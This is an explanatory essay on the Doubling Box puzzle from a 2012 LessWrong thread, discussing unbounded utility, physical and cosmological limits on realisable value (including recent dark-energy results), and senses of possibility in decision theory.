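# Physical limits on unbounded utility, and whether decision procedures should be tested in impossible worlds

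## The Doubling Box and the exchange about impossible worlds

Much of the work in decision theory consists of inventing awkward cases and asking what a given theory recommends in them. Some of these cases need rewards that grow without limit, which known physics seems to forbid because there is only so much matter within anyone's reach.

People have long disagreed about whether it matters that a decision problem is physically impossible. In 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli devised what became the St. Petersburg game, in which a prize doubles with every toss of a coin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Buffon and Fontaine objected in the same century that the game rests on a promise nobody could keep. Others think such idealised problems are worth solving anyway. In 2012 a handful of people on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and decision-making,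 briefly restated both positions, and one of them also questioned the role of the word "impossible" in the argument.

### Utility, expected utility and decision procedures

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how strongly an agent prefers them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Staying dry with free hands is worth 10 to her, staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5, and getting wet is worth 0.

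The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the chance of rain is 0.6, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Under expected utility theory, an agent should pick the option with the highest expected utility, so the walker should take the umbrella. The sizes of the utilities matter, not only their order. If they were 8, 4 and 2 instead of 10, 5 and 0, she would rank the outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella at home would have an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it only 4.

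An agent's utilities represent which gambles it would accept. If getting nothing has utility 0, an agent that assigns 8 to one outcome and 4 to another is indifferent between getting the second for certain and a fair coin toss that yields either the first or nothing. Utility differs from money, as Daniel Bernoulli saw in 1738. It may be sensible for a rich man, but not a pauper, to pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, so the same coins must be worth different amounts to the two of them.

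A *decision procedure* is a method that takes an agent's beliefs, preferences and options and returns a choice. One is to calculate the expected utility of each option and pick the option with the highest. Another, for the walker, is to take the umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not. With her original values of 10, 5 and 0, this rule of thumb agrees with expected utility theory at every chance of rain, and it requires no multiplication. But suppose she catches a cold, so that getting wet is now worth −10. At a 40 percent chance of rain, she would follow the rule and leave the umbrella, for an expected utility of 2, when taking it would give her 5.

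A *decision criterion* is the standard that makes a choice rational, however the agent reached it. Many theorists intend expected utility theory only as a criterion. The Encyclopedia.com entry on *Decision Theory* describes maximising expected utility as "a way of assessing the results of such procedures" rather than as a procedure itself. By that standard, a healthy walker who follows her rule of thumb chooses rationally, even if she has never heard of expected utility.

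Utility functions also differ in whether they have an upper limit. Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips and values each one at 1. A thousand paperclips are worth 1,000 to it, and for any number, some conceivable outcome is worth more, so its utility function is *unbounded*. Suppose instead that *n* paperclips are worth 10 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) to the agent, so one is worth 5, two are worth 7.5 and three are worth 8.75. The agent still always prefers to have another paperclip, but no number of them is worth as much as 10, so its utility function is *bounded*.

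### The box

On 6 August 2012, a LessWrong user called Mestroyer posted *The Doubling Box*. A sealed box holds a token that its owner can redeem for one *utilon*, a unit of utility. The contents double every day the box stays shut. Opening the box stops the doubling for good, and the owner keeps the tokens inside. The owner is immortal, has no other source of utilons, and will always have something to spend tokens on. An owner who never opens the box gets nothing. The problem is to decide how long the owner should wait.

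After ten days the box holds 1,024 utilons, and after thirty days a little over a billion. Waiting one more day is always twice as good as opening the box now. But an owner who acts on that reasoning every day never opens the box and gets no utilons, which is the worst possible outcome.

Mestroyer anticipated the obvious reply that nobody should have an unbounded utility function, and warned that anyone who drew this moral was "in danger of amputating the wrong limb". If the owner's utilities have a ceiling of 10, the box can hold 5 on the first day, 7.5 on the second and 8.75 on the third, approaching 10 but never reaching it. Waiting another day is still always better, and waiting forever still yields nothing. Discounting later days doesn't help much either, because a box's contents can grow in value fast enough to make up for the discount. When commenters proposed combining a ceiling with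 a discount, Mestroyer described a box that makes all its improvements in a short interval just after the present and then vanishes. Mestroyer's own solution was for a finite mind to wait as long as it can while still making sure that it stops.

So the puzzle about when to stop requires only an endless series of chances to do better, not an unbounded utility function. The original box also requires that the tokens can always buy twice as much tomorrow, and this assumption started the argument about physics.

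### What the commenters said

A commenter whose account no longer exists imagined giving the box to Clippy, an agent that values only paperclips, with each paperclip worth one utilon. If Clippy waits a year while the reward doubles daily, the box must produce 2^365.25 paperclips, or about 8.9 × 10^109. The observable universe contains only an estimated 10^80 atoms. The commenter had guessed that things would get this strange only after a century of doubling. To produce that many paperclips, the commenter suggested, the box might have to exceed the speed of light, convert the past into paperclips, or reach into other branches of a universe that splits into many worlds. It would also have to keep the paperclips from decaying or collapsing into black holes, even though, under the terms of the puzzle, it loses its power as soon as Clippy opens it.

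The same comment also objects that the offer is circular. Clippy needs physics to work out what its options are worth. If the box can deliver only by rewriting physics, then Clippy's calculation depends on the new laws, the new laws depend on what the box has to deliver, and what the box has to deliver depends on Clippy's calculation. The commenter thought that by the second year, either this circle would have a settled solution, which Clippy could hardly know in advance, or Clippy would no longer understand what it would be getting.

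Another reader pointed out that utility need not be proportional to the amount of any particular kind of stuff. If one paperclip were worth 2 utilons, two worth 4 and twenty worth 2^20, the box could double its owner's utility by adding a single paperclip each day. A year of doubling would take fewer than 400 paperclips and break no law of nature. This is correct, so the sum with 109 zeros is a problem for Clippy but not for every possible owner of the box. But if the universe has room for only finitely many paperclips, the box will eventually be unable to add another, and the doubling will fail for this owner too.

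Mitchell_Porter did not dispute any of the physics, but replied that the case is not supposed to be possible in our world. Mitchell_Porter considered such cases useful for testing how general decision procedures are: "do they work in all possible worlds?" For readers who wanted a physics to go with the puzzle, Mitchell_Porter suggested picturing "a network of replicating baby universes linked by wormholes".

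Vaniver took the opposite view, phrasing it as an old saying that part of the strength of a real decision-maker is that "your decision procedures choose less well in impossible worlds ...". The reasoning seems to be that a procedure that did equally well in both would not be using what the decision-maker knows about the world.

Nisan objected to the word "impossible". A world that can support the production of any number of paperclips is not an impossible world, Nisan wrote, because "The speed of light is a contingent fact", meaning one that could have been otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction about a coin that has to spin faster than light, a supposition that violates a contingent law of nature but is "not logically impossible". In philosophy, an *impossible world* is usually one where a logical or metaphysical impossibility holds, such as a square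 with no corners. Vaniver was using the phrase more loosely, for a world unlike any that physics allows.

Someone then asked why the old saw has to be true, and Vaniver replied that it doesn't. He said that procedures that rely on knowledge about reality are "faster/better/cheaper" than those that don't, and that specialising for one's actual situation is often useful, though it reduces flexibility. This claim is much weaker than the saw. It treats choosing badly in strange worlds as a side effect of choosing quickly and with little effort in familiar ones, rather than as a strength in itself. The walker's rule about umbrellas is similarly quick because it assumes her usual health.

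In this modest form, Vaniver's position hardly depends on the word "impossible", which Nisan attacked, because a shortcut is just as useful if the worlds where it fails are possible but its user will never visit them. The position also doesn't flatly contradict Mitchell_Porter, who described what the test measures but didn't discuss how much is worth giving up for generality. The remaining disagreement is over whether failing the test is a defect.

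### Three claims about unlimited value

Commenters on *The Doubling Box* sometimes switch between three claims without saying so. The first is that the agent's utility function is unbounded, meaning that for any number there is a conceivable outcome worth more. The second is that *realisable utility*, the utility of outcomes that can come about under a given set of physical laws and conditions, is unbounded. The third is that an option has infinite expected utility. The utility function depends only on the agent's preferences, while realisable utility also depends on the universe, and expected utility depends on the agent's probabilities.

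An agent can have an unbounded utility function even if the utility it can realise is limited, as Clippy's case shows. Suppose there is only enough matter for 10^80 paperclips. Clippy would still prefer 10^81 and value them ten times as highly, but it couldn't have them. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, make the same point about money. Sums of money, and quantities of anything physical that money could stand for, are bounded, so the usefulness people assign to them is finite "even if utility functions are unbounded". They conclude that theorists don't need to bound the utility function when wealth is already bounded. If realisable utility has no limit, however, neither does the utility function, because any outcome an agent could bring about is also a conceivable outcome.

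The commenter who did the arithmetic for Clippy allowed that Clippy's utility function might be unbounded before asking what physical state could correspond to it. Others were less careful, including one who joked that a finite creature should never use a utility function with infinities in it. Someone replied that a utility function describes people's ends and isn't something they adopt as a means to those ends. That seems right, and it means we can't infer the shape of anyone's preferences directly from the size of the universe. The commenter who had joked then made a better point, that someone who has done only a finite amount of computation can't be very confident of having distinguished an unbounded utility function from one with an enormous finite bound.

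Next, let the box work exactly as described, and let Clippy do nothing except name a day for opening it. Realisable utility is now unbounded. But opening the box after *n* days is worth exactly 2ⁿ, which is finite, and never opening it is worth 0, so Clippy has no option with infinite expected utility. Give Clippy a coin and this changes. One commenter suggested tossing the coin every day and opening the box at the first heads. Clippy then has a half chance of 1 utilon, a quarter chance of 2, an eighth chance of 4 and so on, and the expected utility is

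½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …,

which grows past every number. What Clippy actually receives will still be finite, however the coin falls. Another commenter found this weird. It is, but there is no contradiction in it, since a weighted sum over endlessly many finite prizes need not itself be finite.

How easily an unbounded utility function leads to infinite expectations depends on which gambles a theory admits. The discussion below *Utility need not be bounded*, a later LessWrong post, compares two sets of axioms on this point. Leonard Savage's axioms admit a wide range of gambles. Combined with an unbounded utility function, they yield options of infinite utility, which contradict the axioms, so every utility function that fits the axioms is bounded. In the system of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, a theorist cannot construct gambles at will, and utility can be unbounded even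 though every prospect has a finite value.

An agent can calculate an infinite expectation even where realisable utility has a limit, because it uses its own probabilities and may be wrong about physics. Suppose Clippy is in the universe with room for 10^80 paperclips, but thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the box and the coin would work as promised. A thousandth of an infinite expectation is still infinite, so Clippy rates the option above any finite prize, even though no outcome worth more than 10^80 utilons can occur.

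Infinite utility also differs from unbounded utility. *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* describes a patient who can do nothing and die within weeks, or have surgery that will bring either a long and happy life or immediate death. If the long life has infinite utility, then surgery has infinite expected utility at any fixed chance of success, however small. But the patient prefers no other outcome to the long life, so the utility scale is bounded, with an infinite number at its top. If utilities must be ordinary real numbers, an option can have infinite expected utility only if the utility function is unbounded, because an average of values that never exceed 10 cannot exceed 10. The Doubling Box involves no infinite utilities, since its contents are finite on every day.

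A theorist who confuses these claims may choose the wrong remedy. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, observes that many decision theorists have declared unbounded utilities irrational to keep expectations finite. He considers this a serious drawback because it obliges people to change their values even in finite cases. The two paperclip functions illustrate his objection. An agent that values each paperclip at 1 prefers an even chance of ten paperclips, with an expected utility of 5, to three for certain, with a utility of 3. Under the bounded function, which stays below 10, the agent prefers the three, because their utility is 8.75 and the gamble's expected utility is just under 5. A higher bound would move this reversal to larger numbers of paperclips, but any bound forces a reversal at some finite number. If physics already keeps every expectation finite, there is no need to change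 the agent's values for that purpose. But if an agent's doubts about physics are enough to make some expectations infinite, appealing to the size of the universe won't rule them out.

The 2012 thread leaves two questions open. The first, about physics, is whether the laws of nature limit realisable utility, and whether any such limit holds for all agents or only for those who, like Clippy, value things by how many there are. The second, about method, is whether, if there is such a limit, doing badly in a world without one counts against a decision procedure.

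## Where physical limits stop the doubling

Suppose the Doubling Box makes paperclips that weigh one gram each, and holds 2ⁿ of them on day *n*. After a month its contents weigh about a thousand tonnes, which would fit in a warehouse. Within a year they outgrow the observable universe:

| Day | What the doubling passes | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| 93 | Mass of the Earth | 6 × 10^27 grams |
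| 111 | Mass of the Sun | 2 × 10^33 grams |
| 152 | Mass of the Milky Way and its neighbourhood | 3 × 10^45 grams |
| 266 | Number of atoms in the observable universe | 10^80 |

The figure for the Milky Way comes from Sandberg and Manheim's *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (2021), a paper about how much our decisions can achieve under known physics. The figure includes all mass within 652,000 light-years. Only about 6.5 percent of that mass is ordinary matter, and the rest is dark matter, which nobody knows how to make into anything. If the box can use only ordinary matter, the supply runs out on day 148 instead of day 152. Because the quantity doubles every day, a thousandfold error in the supply would move the date by only about ten days.

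The last row compares the number of paperclips with the number of atoms. This overstates how long the doubling could last, because it assumes one atom per paperclip. Most atoms are hydrogen, and 10^80 hydrogen atoms weigh about 1.7 × 10^56 grams. One-gram paperclips would use up that mass on day 187.

### What the speed of light rules out

The box would fail well before day 152, because most of the galaxy is too far away for its matter to arrive in time. On day 111 the box needs more matter than the Sun contains. If nothing travels faster than light, it can have drawn only on matter within 111 light-days by then, and that region contains the Sun, its planets, some comets and very little else. The nearest other star is more than four light-years away, so matter from it would take years to arrive, and the box's contents are due to double again the next day.

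More generally, if matter has an average density ρ, the amount within reach after a time *t* is at most (4π/3)ρ(*ct*)³, where *c* is the speed of light. This limit grows with the cube of time, so it rises by only about 3 percent between day 100 and day 101, while the amount the box requires doubles. Any quantity that doubles at regular intervals eventually exceeds the limit, however dense the matter or slow the doubling.

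Sandberg and Manheim apply the same reasoning to economic growth. An economy that grew by 2 percent a year for 100,000 years would end up 10^860 times its present size. Light takes about that long to cross the Milky Way, so the economy could draw on the resources of little more than one galaxy. They imagine converting all the galaxy's mass into 4 × 10^40 people, ignoring the need for food and air. Even if each person produced a googol (10^100) dollars' worth of value every year, growth over the whole period would average only 0.3 percent a year.

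A total that grows with the cube of time still has no upper limit. In an infinite universe that lasted forever and didn't expand, the number of paperclips could double each time the total waiting time grew by 26 percent, so the doublings would come further and further apart but never stop. The owner would always do better by waiting longer, but would get nothing by waiting forever. The speed of light therefore rules out the box as Mestroyer described it, but doesn't solve the puzzle of when to open it.

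### Why accelerating expansion makes the total finite

To get a finite total, we also need the fact that our universe's expansion is accelerating. Distant galaxies recede from us faster and faster, and light that leaves here today will never reach most of them.

Let *a*(*t*) be the *scale factor*, the size of the universe at time *t* relative to its size today. In a short time d*t*, light covers a distance *c* d*t*. Space will have stretched by then, so this corresponds to a distance of only *c* d*t*/*a*(*t*) on a map of the universe as it is today. Adding up all these steps gives the farthest place, on today's map, that a signal from here can ever reach:

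χ = *c* ∫ d*t*/*a*(*t*), from now to infinity.

If this integral is finite, there is an *event horizon* at distance χ, and nothing sent from here today can ever arrive beyond it.

Whether the integral is finite depends on what fills the universe. Cosmologists describe each ingredient by its *equation of state* *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. Ordinary matter and dark matter have *w* = 0. If an ingredient with *w* above −1 dominates, the scale factor grows as *t* to the power 2/(3(1 + *w*)), and the integral is finite only if this power is greater than 1, which requires *w* below −1/3. With matter alone the power is 2/3, so there is no horizon and a traveller can eventually reach any galaxy. *Dark energy* is whatever makes the expansion accelerate. In the standard model of cosmology it is a constant property of empty space with *w* = −1, so the scale factor eventually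 grows exponentially and there is a horizon.

Sandberg and Manheim put the horizon, the farthest distance we can ever reach, at 14.5 billion light-years. We can see galaxies that are now as far as 46.5 billion light-years away, because their light set out when they were much closer, but the reachable region is only about 3 percent of the volume we can see. At today's average density of matter, about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre, the reachable region contains roughly 3 × 10⁵² kilograms. A box that could collect all of it at once would run out of matter on day 185. The reachable region, measured in today's distances, shrinks the longer anyone waits to set out.

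### Limits on time, computation and information

Utility could be infinite even if the amount of matter is finite. Suppose Clippy assigns each paperclip one unit of utility for every day it exists. A single paperclip that lasted forever would then have infinite utility. Similarly, an agent that valued thoughts rather than objects could have endlessly many thoughts with the same brain, if the brain never wore out.

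In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way to do this with a finite store of energy. As Sandberg and Manheim recount it, a civilisation in an ever colder universe would hibernate for longer and longer periods and think only while awake. Thinking takes less energy in colder surroundings. If the temperature halves between one waking period and the next, the same amount of thinking takes half as much energy each time. If the first period takes 1 unit of energy, the total never exceeds 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 units, however many times the civilisation wakes up.

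Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued in 2000 that a mind can't think forever on a finite store of energy if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Accelerating expansion creates an event horizon, which emits faint radiation whose temperature never falls to zero. Once a mind has cooled to that temperature, waiting longer doesn't reduce the energy it needs to think. It must use at least a fixed amount of energy each time it corrects an error, so a finite store allows only finitely many corrections. Matter may not last either. Sandberg and Manheim expect protons to decay eventually and black holes to evaporate, leaving isolated particles that can no longer affect one another. No experiment has yet detected proton decay, so this part of their case is less secure than the limit set by the speed of light.

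There are also limits on how much information a region can hold. Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981 that a sphere of radius *R* with energy *E* inside it can hold at most

*I* ≤ 2π*RE*/(ħ*c*),

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Raphael Bousso's later bound depends on the region's surface area *A* instead:

*I* ≤ *c*³*A*/(4*G*ħ),

where *G* is Newton's gravitational constant. (Both formulas count in units of about 1.44 bits, a difference that hardly matters at this scale.) Roughly, storing more information in the same space takes more energy, and a region with too much energy in it collapses into a black hole.

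Sandberg and Manheim use Bekenstein's bound to calculate that the reachable universe can hold about 8.3 × 10^121 bits. It could therefore be in 2 to that power different states, a number with about 2.5 × 10^121 digits. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the Milky Way alone a capacity of 10^134 bits, more than the whole reachable universe, by multiplying a storage limit per cubic centimetre by the galaxy's volume. But Bousso's bound grows with area, so a larger region can hold less per cubic centimetre. Their appendix gives a more sensible figure for the galaxy, 2.5 × 10^106 bits. The error doesn't affect their argument, which only needs the number to be finite.

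Changing from one state to another also takes time. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy *E* needs at least πħ/(2*E*) to reach a state that is perfectly distinguishable from its present one. This limits the system to about 6 × 10^33 changes per second for each joule. A computer with finite energy and time can therefore go through only finitely many steps, even if it uses all its energy for calculating.

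### Sandberg and Manheim's argument

Sandberg and Manheim conclude from these limits that the value at stake in any decision is finite. They assume that a decision matters only through what it causes, and everything it can cause lies inside the event horizon. They also assume that at some point in the far future nothing will depend on what anyone does now. Within that region and time, the bounds on information and computation allow only finitely many distinguishable outcomes.

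They then assume that value is either an objective function of the physical world or something that a physical brain assigns. In both cases, two outcomes can differ in value only if they differ physically. There are therefore only finitely many realisable outcomes for a utility function to assign numbers to. One of these numbers must be the largest (or tie for largest), so realisable utility has a maximum.

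The argument is valid, and it applies to Mestroyer's box as well as the original. Mestroyer's box has a utility ceiling of 10, so it never needs a large amount of utility, but it does need endlessly many outcomes, each slightly better than the last. If there are only finitely many outcomes, the improvements end, and the owner should open the box on the day of the last improvement.

However, the argument doesn't set a single ceiling for all agents. Physics limits how many outcomes there are, but not how much an agent's utility can differ from one outcome to the next. With only three possible outcomes, an agent could assign them utilities of 0, 1 and 10^1000. It would then prefer a one-in-a-googol chance of the best outcome, and otherwise the worst, to the middle outcome for certain. So an agent with bounded utility may in practice behave much like one with unbounded utility.

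#### Preferences that seem to need infinity

Some people hold that one good is worth more than any amount of another, for example that no number of bananas could make up for a death. Such preferences are called *lexicographic*, by analogy with a dictionary, where every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow. If a life is worth more than any number of bananas, it might seem that its value must be infinite.

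Sandberg and Manheim reply that in a finite universe, large finite weights are enough to represent lexicographic preferences. In their example, good A is lexicographically better than good B, which is lexicographically better than good C, and *M* is the largest number of any one of these goods that the universe has room for. They give each C a weight of 1, each B a weight of *M* + 1 and each A a weight of *M*² + 1.

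The weight for A is too small. If *M* = 2, the weights for C, B and A are 1, 3 and 5, so two Bs are worth 6 and outrank one A, which the preference forbids. The same happens for every larger *M*, because *M* Bs are worth *M*² + *M*. A weight of (*M* + 1)² for A repairs the formula. For *M* = 2, one A is then worth 9, while two Bs and two Cs together are worth 8. In general, all the Bs and Cs that could exist are worth *M*(*M* + 1) + *M* = *M*² + 2*M*, which is one less than (*M* + 1)². The repaired weights work like place values in ordinary numbers, where a larger tens digit can't make up for a smaller hundreds digit.

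The idea is sound, but it only reproduces the agent's choices between outcomes that are certain. If the same agent is offered either one B for certain or a 25 percent chance of an A, the B is worth 3 and the gamble 2.25 under the repaired weights, so the formula ranks the B higher. But someone who thinks any chance of an A is better than any number of Bs would take the gamble. A finite weight can represent this preference only if there is a smallest probability that the agent takes into account. Sandberg and Manheim argue for such a minimum on the grounds that a rational agent can ignore probabilities too small for any possible evidence to overcome. That is a claim about rational belief, and it doesn't follow from there being finitely many outcomes.

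#### When utility grows faster than matter

In the discussion of *The Doubling Box*, an imagined owner values *N* paperclips at 2^*N* utilons, and so needs only one more paperclip a day to keep doubling utility. Neither the speed of light nor the size of the Earth would stop this doubling for a very long time. At one gram a day, the Earth would last about 1.6 × 10^25 years. All the matter inside the event horizon would last about 8 × 10^52 years, if the box gathered it before the expansion of the universe carried it away.

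An owner who cared about information could wait even longer. Sandberg and Manheim note that each extra bit of storage doubles the highest number that a computer can store. An agent that valued only the number in some register could double its utility every day by adding one bit of storage. The reachable universe could hold enough bits for 8.3 × 10^121 days of doubling, though its stars and perhaps its protons would be gone long before then.

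These owners face the same limit, but far later. However steeply utility rises with paperclips or bits, endless doublings need endlessly many different outcomes, and a finite region with finite time doesn't contain them. The limit disappears only if matter and time are both unlimited, except for an owner who values each day that a paperclip exists, who would need only unlimited time and a paperclip that never decays. The limit therefore applies to any agent whose utility depends only on the physical effects of its choices, not just to agents like Clippy that value things by how many there are. Depending on the agent, the doubling stops anywhere from the fourth month to some time after the stars have died.

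#### What the argument leaves unbounded

Clippy's case showed that a utility function can be unbounded even if it has a maximum over realisable outcomes. Sandberg and Manheim sometimes seem to want the stronger conclusion that the function is bounded, because they add that a physical mind must be able to represent any value it assigns. They point out that no memory can hold the exact value of every whole number up to some limit and also the numbers beyond it.

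This is true, but a rule can be much shorter than the list of its results. "Each paperclip is worth 1" is easy for a person to remember, and it assigns a value to every number of paperclips, including numbers nobody could write down. A finite memory limits how many comparisons an agent can carry out. The agent may never be able to work out which of two enormous numbers is larger, but its rule still determines which it prefers.

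### Copies beyond the horizon

A commenter on *The Upper Limit of Value*, the forum post that announced the paper, also challenged the premise that a decision matters only through its effects. The commenter argued that if the universe is infinite, it contains infinitely many exact copies of each of us, who may exist far beyond the event horizon and who make the same decisions we do. If we ought to take their choices into account, the commenter argued, even deciding whether to eat a sandwich has infinitely large stakes.

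The commenter linked this to *Newcomb's problem*, in which a very reliable predictor has prepared a closed box and an open one with a thousand dollars in it. The closed box contains a million dollars if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Some decision theorists would take both boxes, because the player's choice can't change what is already in them. Others would take only the closed box, or *one-box*, because people who do so almost always find a million dollars. One-boxers accept that a choice can count in favour of an outcome it doesn't cause. The commenter argued that anyone who reasons this way about a predictor should reason the same way about their own copies. The copies reach the same decision independently, so nobody has to send a signal faster than light.

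Sandberg and Manheim had partly anticipated this. They hold that whatever lies outside our causal reach has no bearing on what we should do. They also find it odd to use such decision theories this way, because people usually defend them for leading to better consequences, and here they would make consequences impossible to compare. But they concede that this use isn't inconsistent. Their conclusion therefore depends on a view about which outcomes count as outcomes of a choice, and that view can't be derived from physics.

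Their own bounds even give the objection some support. If a region can be in only finitely many distinguishable states, and there are infinitely many regions, then some state must occur infinitely often. This doesn't show that our own region's state recurs, which would also require matter to be distributed randomly enough for every possible arrangement to keep recurring. Nobody knows whether the universe is infinite, either.

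Still, the copies don't make the Doubling Box possible, because each lives in a region like ours and has a box that runs out of matter on the same day as ours. If Clippy and its infinitely many copies open their boxes on day 10, they get 1,024 paperclips each. If they wait until day 11, they get 2,048 each. The total is infinite either way, as it would be if each got a single paperclip, so adding up the paperclips gives Clippy no reason to wait. If Clippy compared the number of paperclips per copy instead, it would prefer day 11, but each box would still have a finite maximum. An infinite universe may therefore make the stakes of a choice infinite without making endless doubling possible for anyone.

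### Whether dark energy is weakening

The event horizon depends on dark energy, and cosmologists have recently begun to doubt that dark energy is constant. In 2021 Sandberg and Manheim wrote that there was no evidence for or against a changing *w*. Since then the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) has produced the largest map of the universe so far. Sound waves in the early universe left a preferred distance between galaxies, now about 500 million light-years. Cosmologists can measure how large this distance appears at different times in the past to work out how fast space was expanding.

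Cosmologists usually summarise the results with the formula *w*(*a*) = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*), where *w*₀ is the value of *w* today and *w*ₐ describes how it has changed. Constant dark energy has *w*₀ = −1 and *w*ₐ = 0. They measure the strength of the evidence against constant dark energy in standard deviations, or σ. If dark energy were constant, a 3σ discrepancy would occur by chance about once in 370 tries, and physicists normally wait for 5σ before claiming a discovery.

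In March 2025 the DESI team reported on its first three years of data. By themselves, these data differed from constant dark energy by only 2.3σ, according to the Czech news report *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě* (Centrum.cz). The discrepancy rose to 3.1σ when the team added data from the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. When the team also added data from supernovae (exploding stars), the discrepancy was 2.8σ, 3.8σ or 4.2σ, depending on the supernova catalogue, according to *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026).

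The answer depended too much on which supernova catalogue was used. Astronomers judge a supernova's distance by how bright it looks, and Turyshev (2026), in *Dark Energy After DESI DR2*, works out how small errors in these brightnesses could look like a change in dark energy. Reanalyses of the supernovae have since brought the catalogues into closer agreement. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) now puts the preference for changing dark energy between 3σ and 3.5σ whichever catalogue is used, and at 2.7σ without any supernovae.

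Other recent results are similar. The Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, combined supernovae, the spacing of galaxies and how gravity bends their light. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) reports a discrepancy of 2.2σ from the survey's own data, 2.3σ with DESI's added and 3.0σ with the microwave background as well. Without the supernovae, 2.6σ remains, so supernova errors can't easily explain all of it. *Supernovae Unite* (2026), which merges two of the main catalogues, reports 3.3σ by the usual test. A Bayesian comparison of the same data, which penalises a theory for each extra adjustable number, shows only a weak preference for changing dark energy.

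Cosmologists disagree about how to interpret this. In Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026), Catherine Heymans of the University of Edinburgh calls herself "very convinced" by DESI's result. The team claims there is only one chance in 50,000 of a fluke, but George Efstathiou of Cambridge says he is even more confident that they have misinterpreted it. There is room for doubt because the data sets don't fit together perfectly. If dark energy is constant, DESI's measurements and the microwave background disagree by between 2σ and 3.7σ, according to *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026). A changing *w* reduces this disagreement, but an undetected error in one of the measurements might also explain it. The evidence has survived more data and better calibration, though it is now weaker than the strongest early figure of 4.2σ. Weakening dark energy is a serious possibility,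 but constant dark energy is far from refuted.

#### What weakening would change

Even if dark energy is weakening, there may still be an event horizon. The integral for χ runs to infinity, so it depends on how dark energy behaves in the far future, which telescopes cannot observe. Today *w* is still well below −1/3. *Supernovae Unite* gives *w*₀ = −0.86 and *w*ₐ = −0.60. If we extend the formula into the future with these values, *w* rises past −1/3 when the universe is 1.9 times its present size. Dark energy then fades away, matter takes over and the horizon disappears. But cosmologists devised the formula to summarise the expansion so far, and Tasinato (2026) notes in *Relaxation Dark Energy* that it does not identify where the expansion is heading.

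In Tasinato's model, dark energy and matter gradually settle into a fixed ratio. As space expands, both then thin out at the same rate, *w* approaches 0, and the acceleration ends. The universe then expands as *t* to the power 2/3, so the integral is infinite and there is no event horizon. The model fits current data about as well as the usual formula, but Tasinato calls the end of acceleration a conditional extrapolation. *Discretely Evanescent Dark Energy* (2025) proposes a different mechanism, in which bubbles of space without dark energy form and collide. If they form often enough, everything within our causal reach loses its dark energy, and again there is no event horizon.

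Dark energy could also recover its strength, in which case the horizon would remain, or its density could become negative, in which case the universe would eventually collapse. A collapse would limit realisable utility even more firmly than a horizon does. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) examines one model of changing dark energy, in which the data favour a negative future density with a probability of 93.8 percent. That figure applies only within the model. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (Ngo, 2026) uses another model to estimate that the universe would last about 35 billion years in total, leaving about 21 billion.

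If the horizon did disappear, it would make little difference to Clippy, whose box would still use up the Sun on day 111. In a universe that expands as *t* to the power 2/3, the distance light can cover, measured on today's map, grows only with the cube root of time. The amount of matter within reach therefore grows in proportion to time, which is even slower than the growth with the cube of time that applies without expansion.

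But the owner who values *N* paperclips at 2^*N* needs only steady growth. The box needs one more gram every day, and in such a universe the supply would never end. There would also be no horizon, and so none of the radiation that spoiled Dyson's scheme. For this owner, endless doubling would then depend on whether matter lasts. Sandberg and Manheim think it unlikely that protons and everything else that known theories expect to decay would all turn out to be stable.

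DESI has now mapped more than 47 million galaxies and quasars. An analysis of all five years of data, which Centrum.cz reports is due in 2027, may settle whether dark energy has changed so far. Predicting what dark energy will do in the far future requires theory, because two models can match over the entire past and still differ on whether there is a horizon.

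## Whether a world with unlimited paperclips is possible

In our universe, the speed of light and the expansion of space would soon stop the Doubling Box. Nisan objected that this doesn't make a world with unlimited paperclips impossible, because light could have had a different speed. Whether the objection works depends partly on what "impossible" means.

### Kinds of possibility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten claims about what cannot happen, on subjects from chess to tax law, and notes that "cannot" doesn't mean the same thing in all of them. Five senses matter for the Doubling Box:

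| Kind of possibility | What makes something possible in this sense | Example of something impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | People have the means to do it | Travelling from London to New York in under an hour |
| Physical | It is compatible with the actual laws of nature | Sending a signal faster than light |
| Metaphysical | Things could have been that way, whether or not the actual laws held | Gold with 78 protons in each atom |
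| Logical | It is consistent with the laws of logic | A box that is both open and not open |
| Epistemic | The agent's knowledge doesn't rule it out | Fred's being the killer, for a detective who has proof that he is innocent |

More things are physically possible than technically possible. Flying to New York in under an hour, for example, is beyond current technology but would break no law of nature. On the usual view, still more things are metaphysically possible, and even more are logically possible. Gold with 78 protons is logically possible because the description contains no contradiction. But Saul Kripke argued that it is metaphysically impossible, because having 79 protons is part of what it is to be gold, so a metal with 78 would be something else, however much it looked like gold.

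Epistemic possibility doesn't fit into this order. Before anyone had investigated gold atoms, nobody could rule out that they had 78 protons, so something metaphysically impossible was epistemically possible. Something metaphysically possible can also be epistemically impossible. For example, you could have got up an hour later this morning, but you know that you didn't.

### What Vaniver and Nisan meant

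Vaniver defended decision procedures that save effort by relying on what their user knows about reality, so the worlds they neglect are epistemically impossible. Nisan replied that the speed of light is contingent, which is a point about metaphysical possibility.

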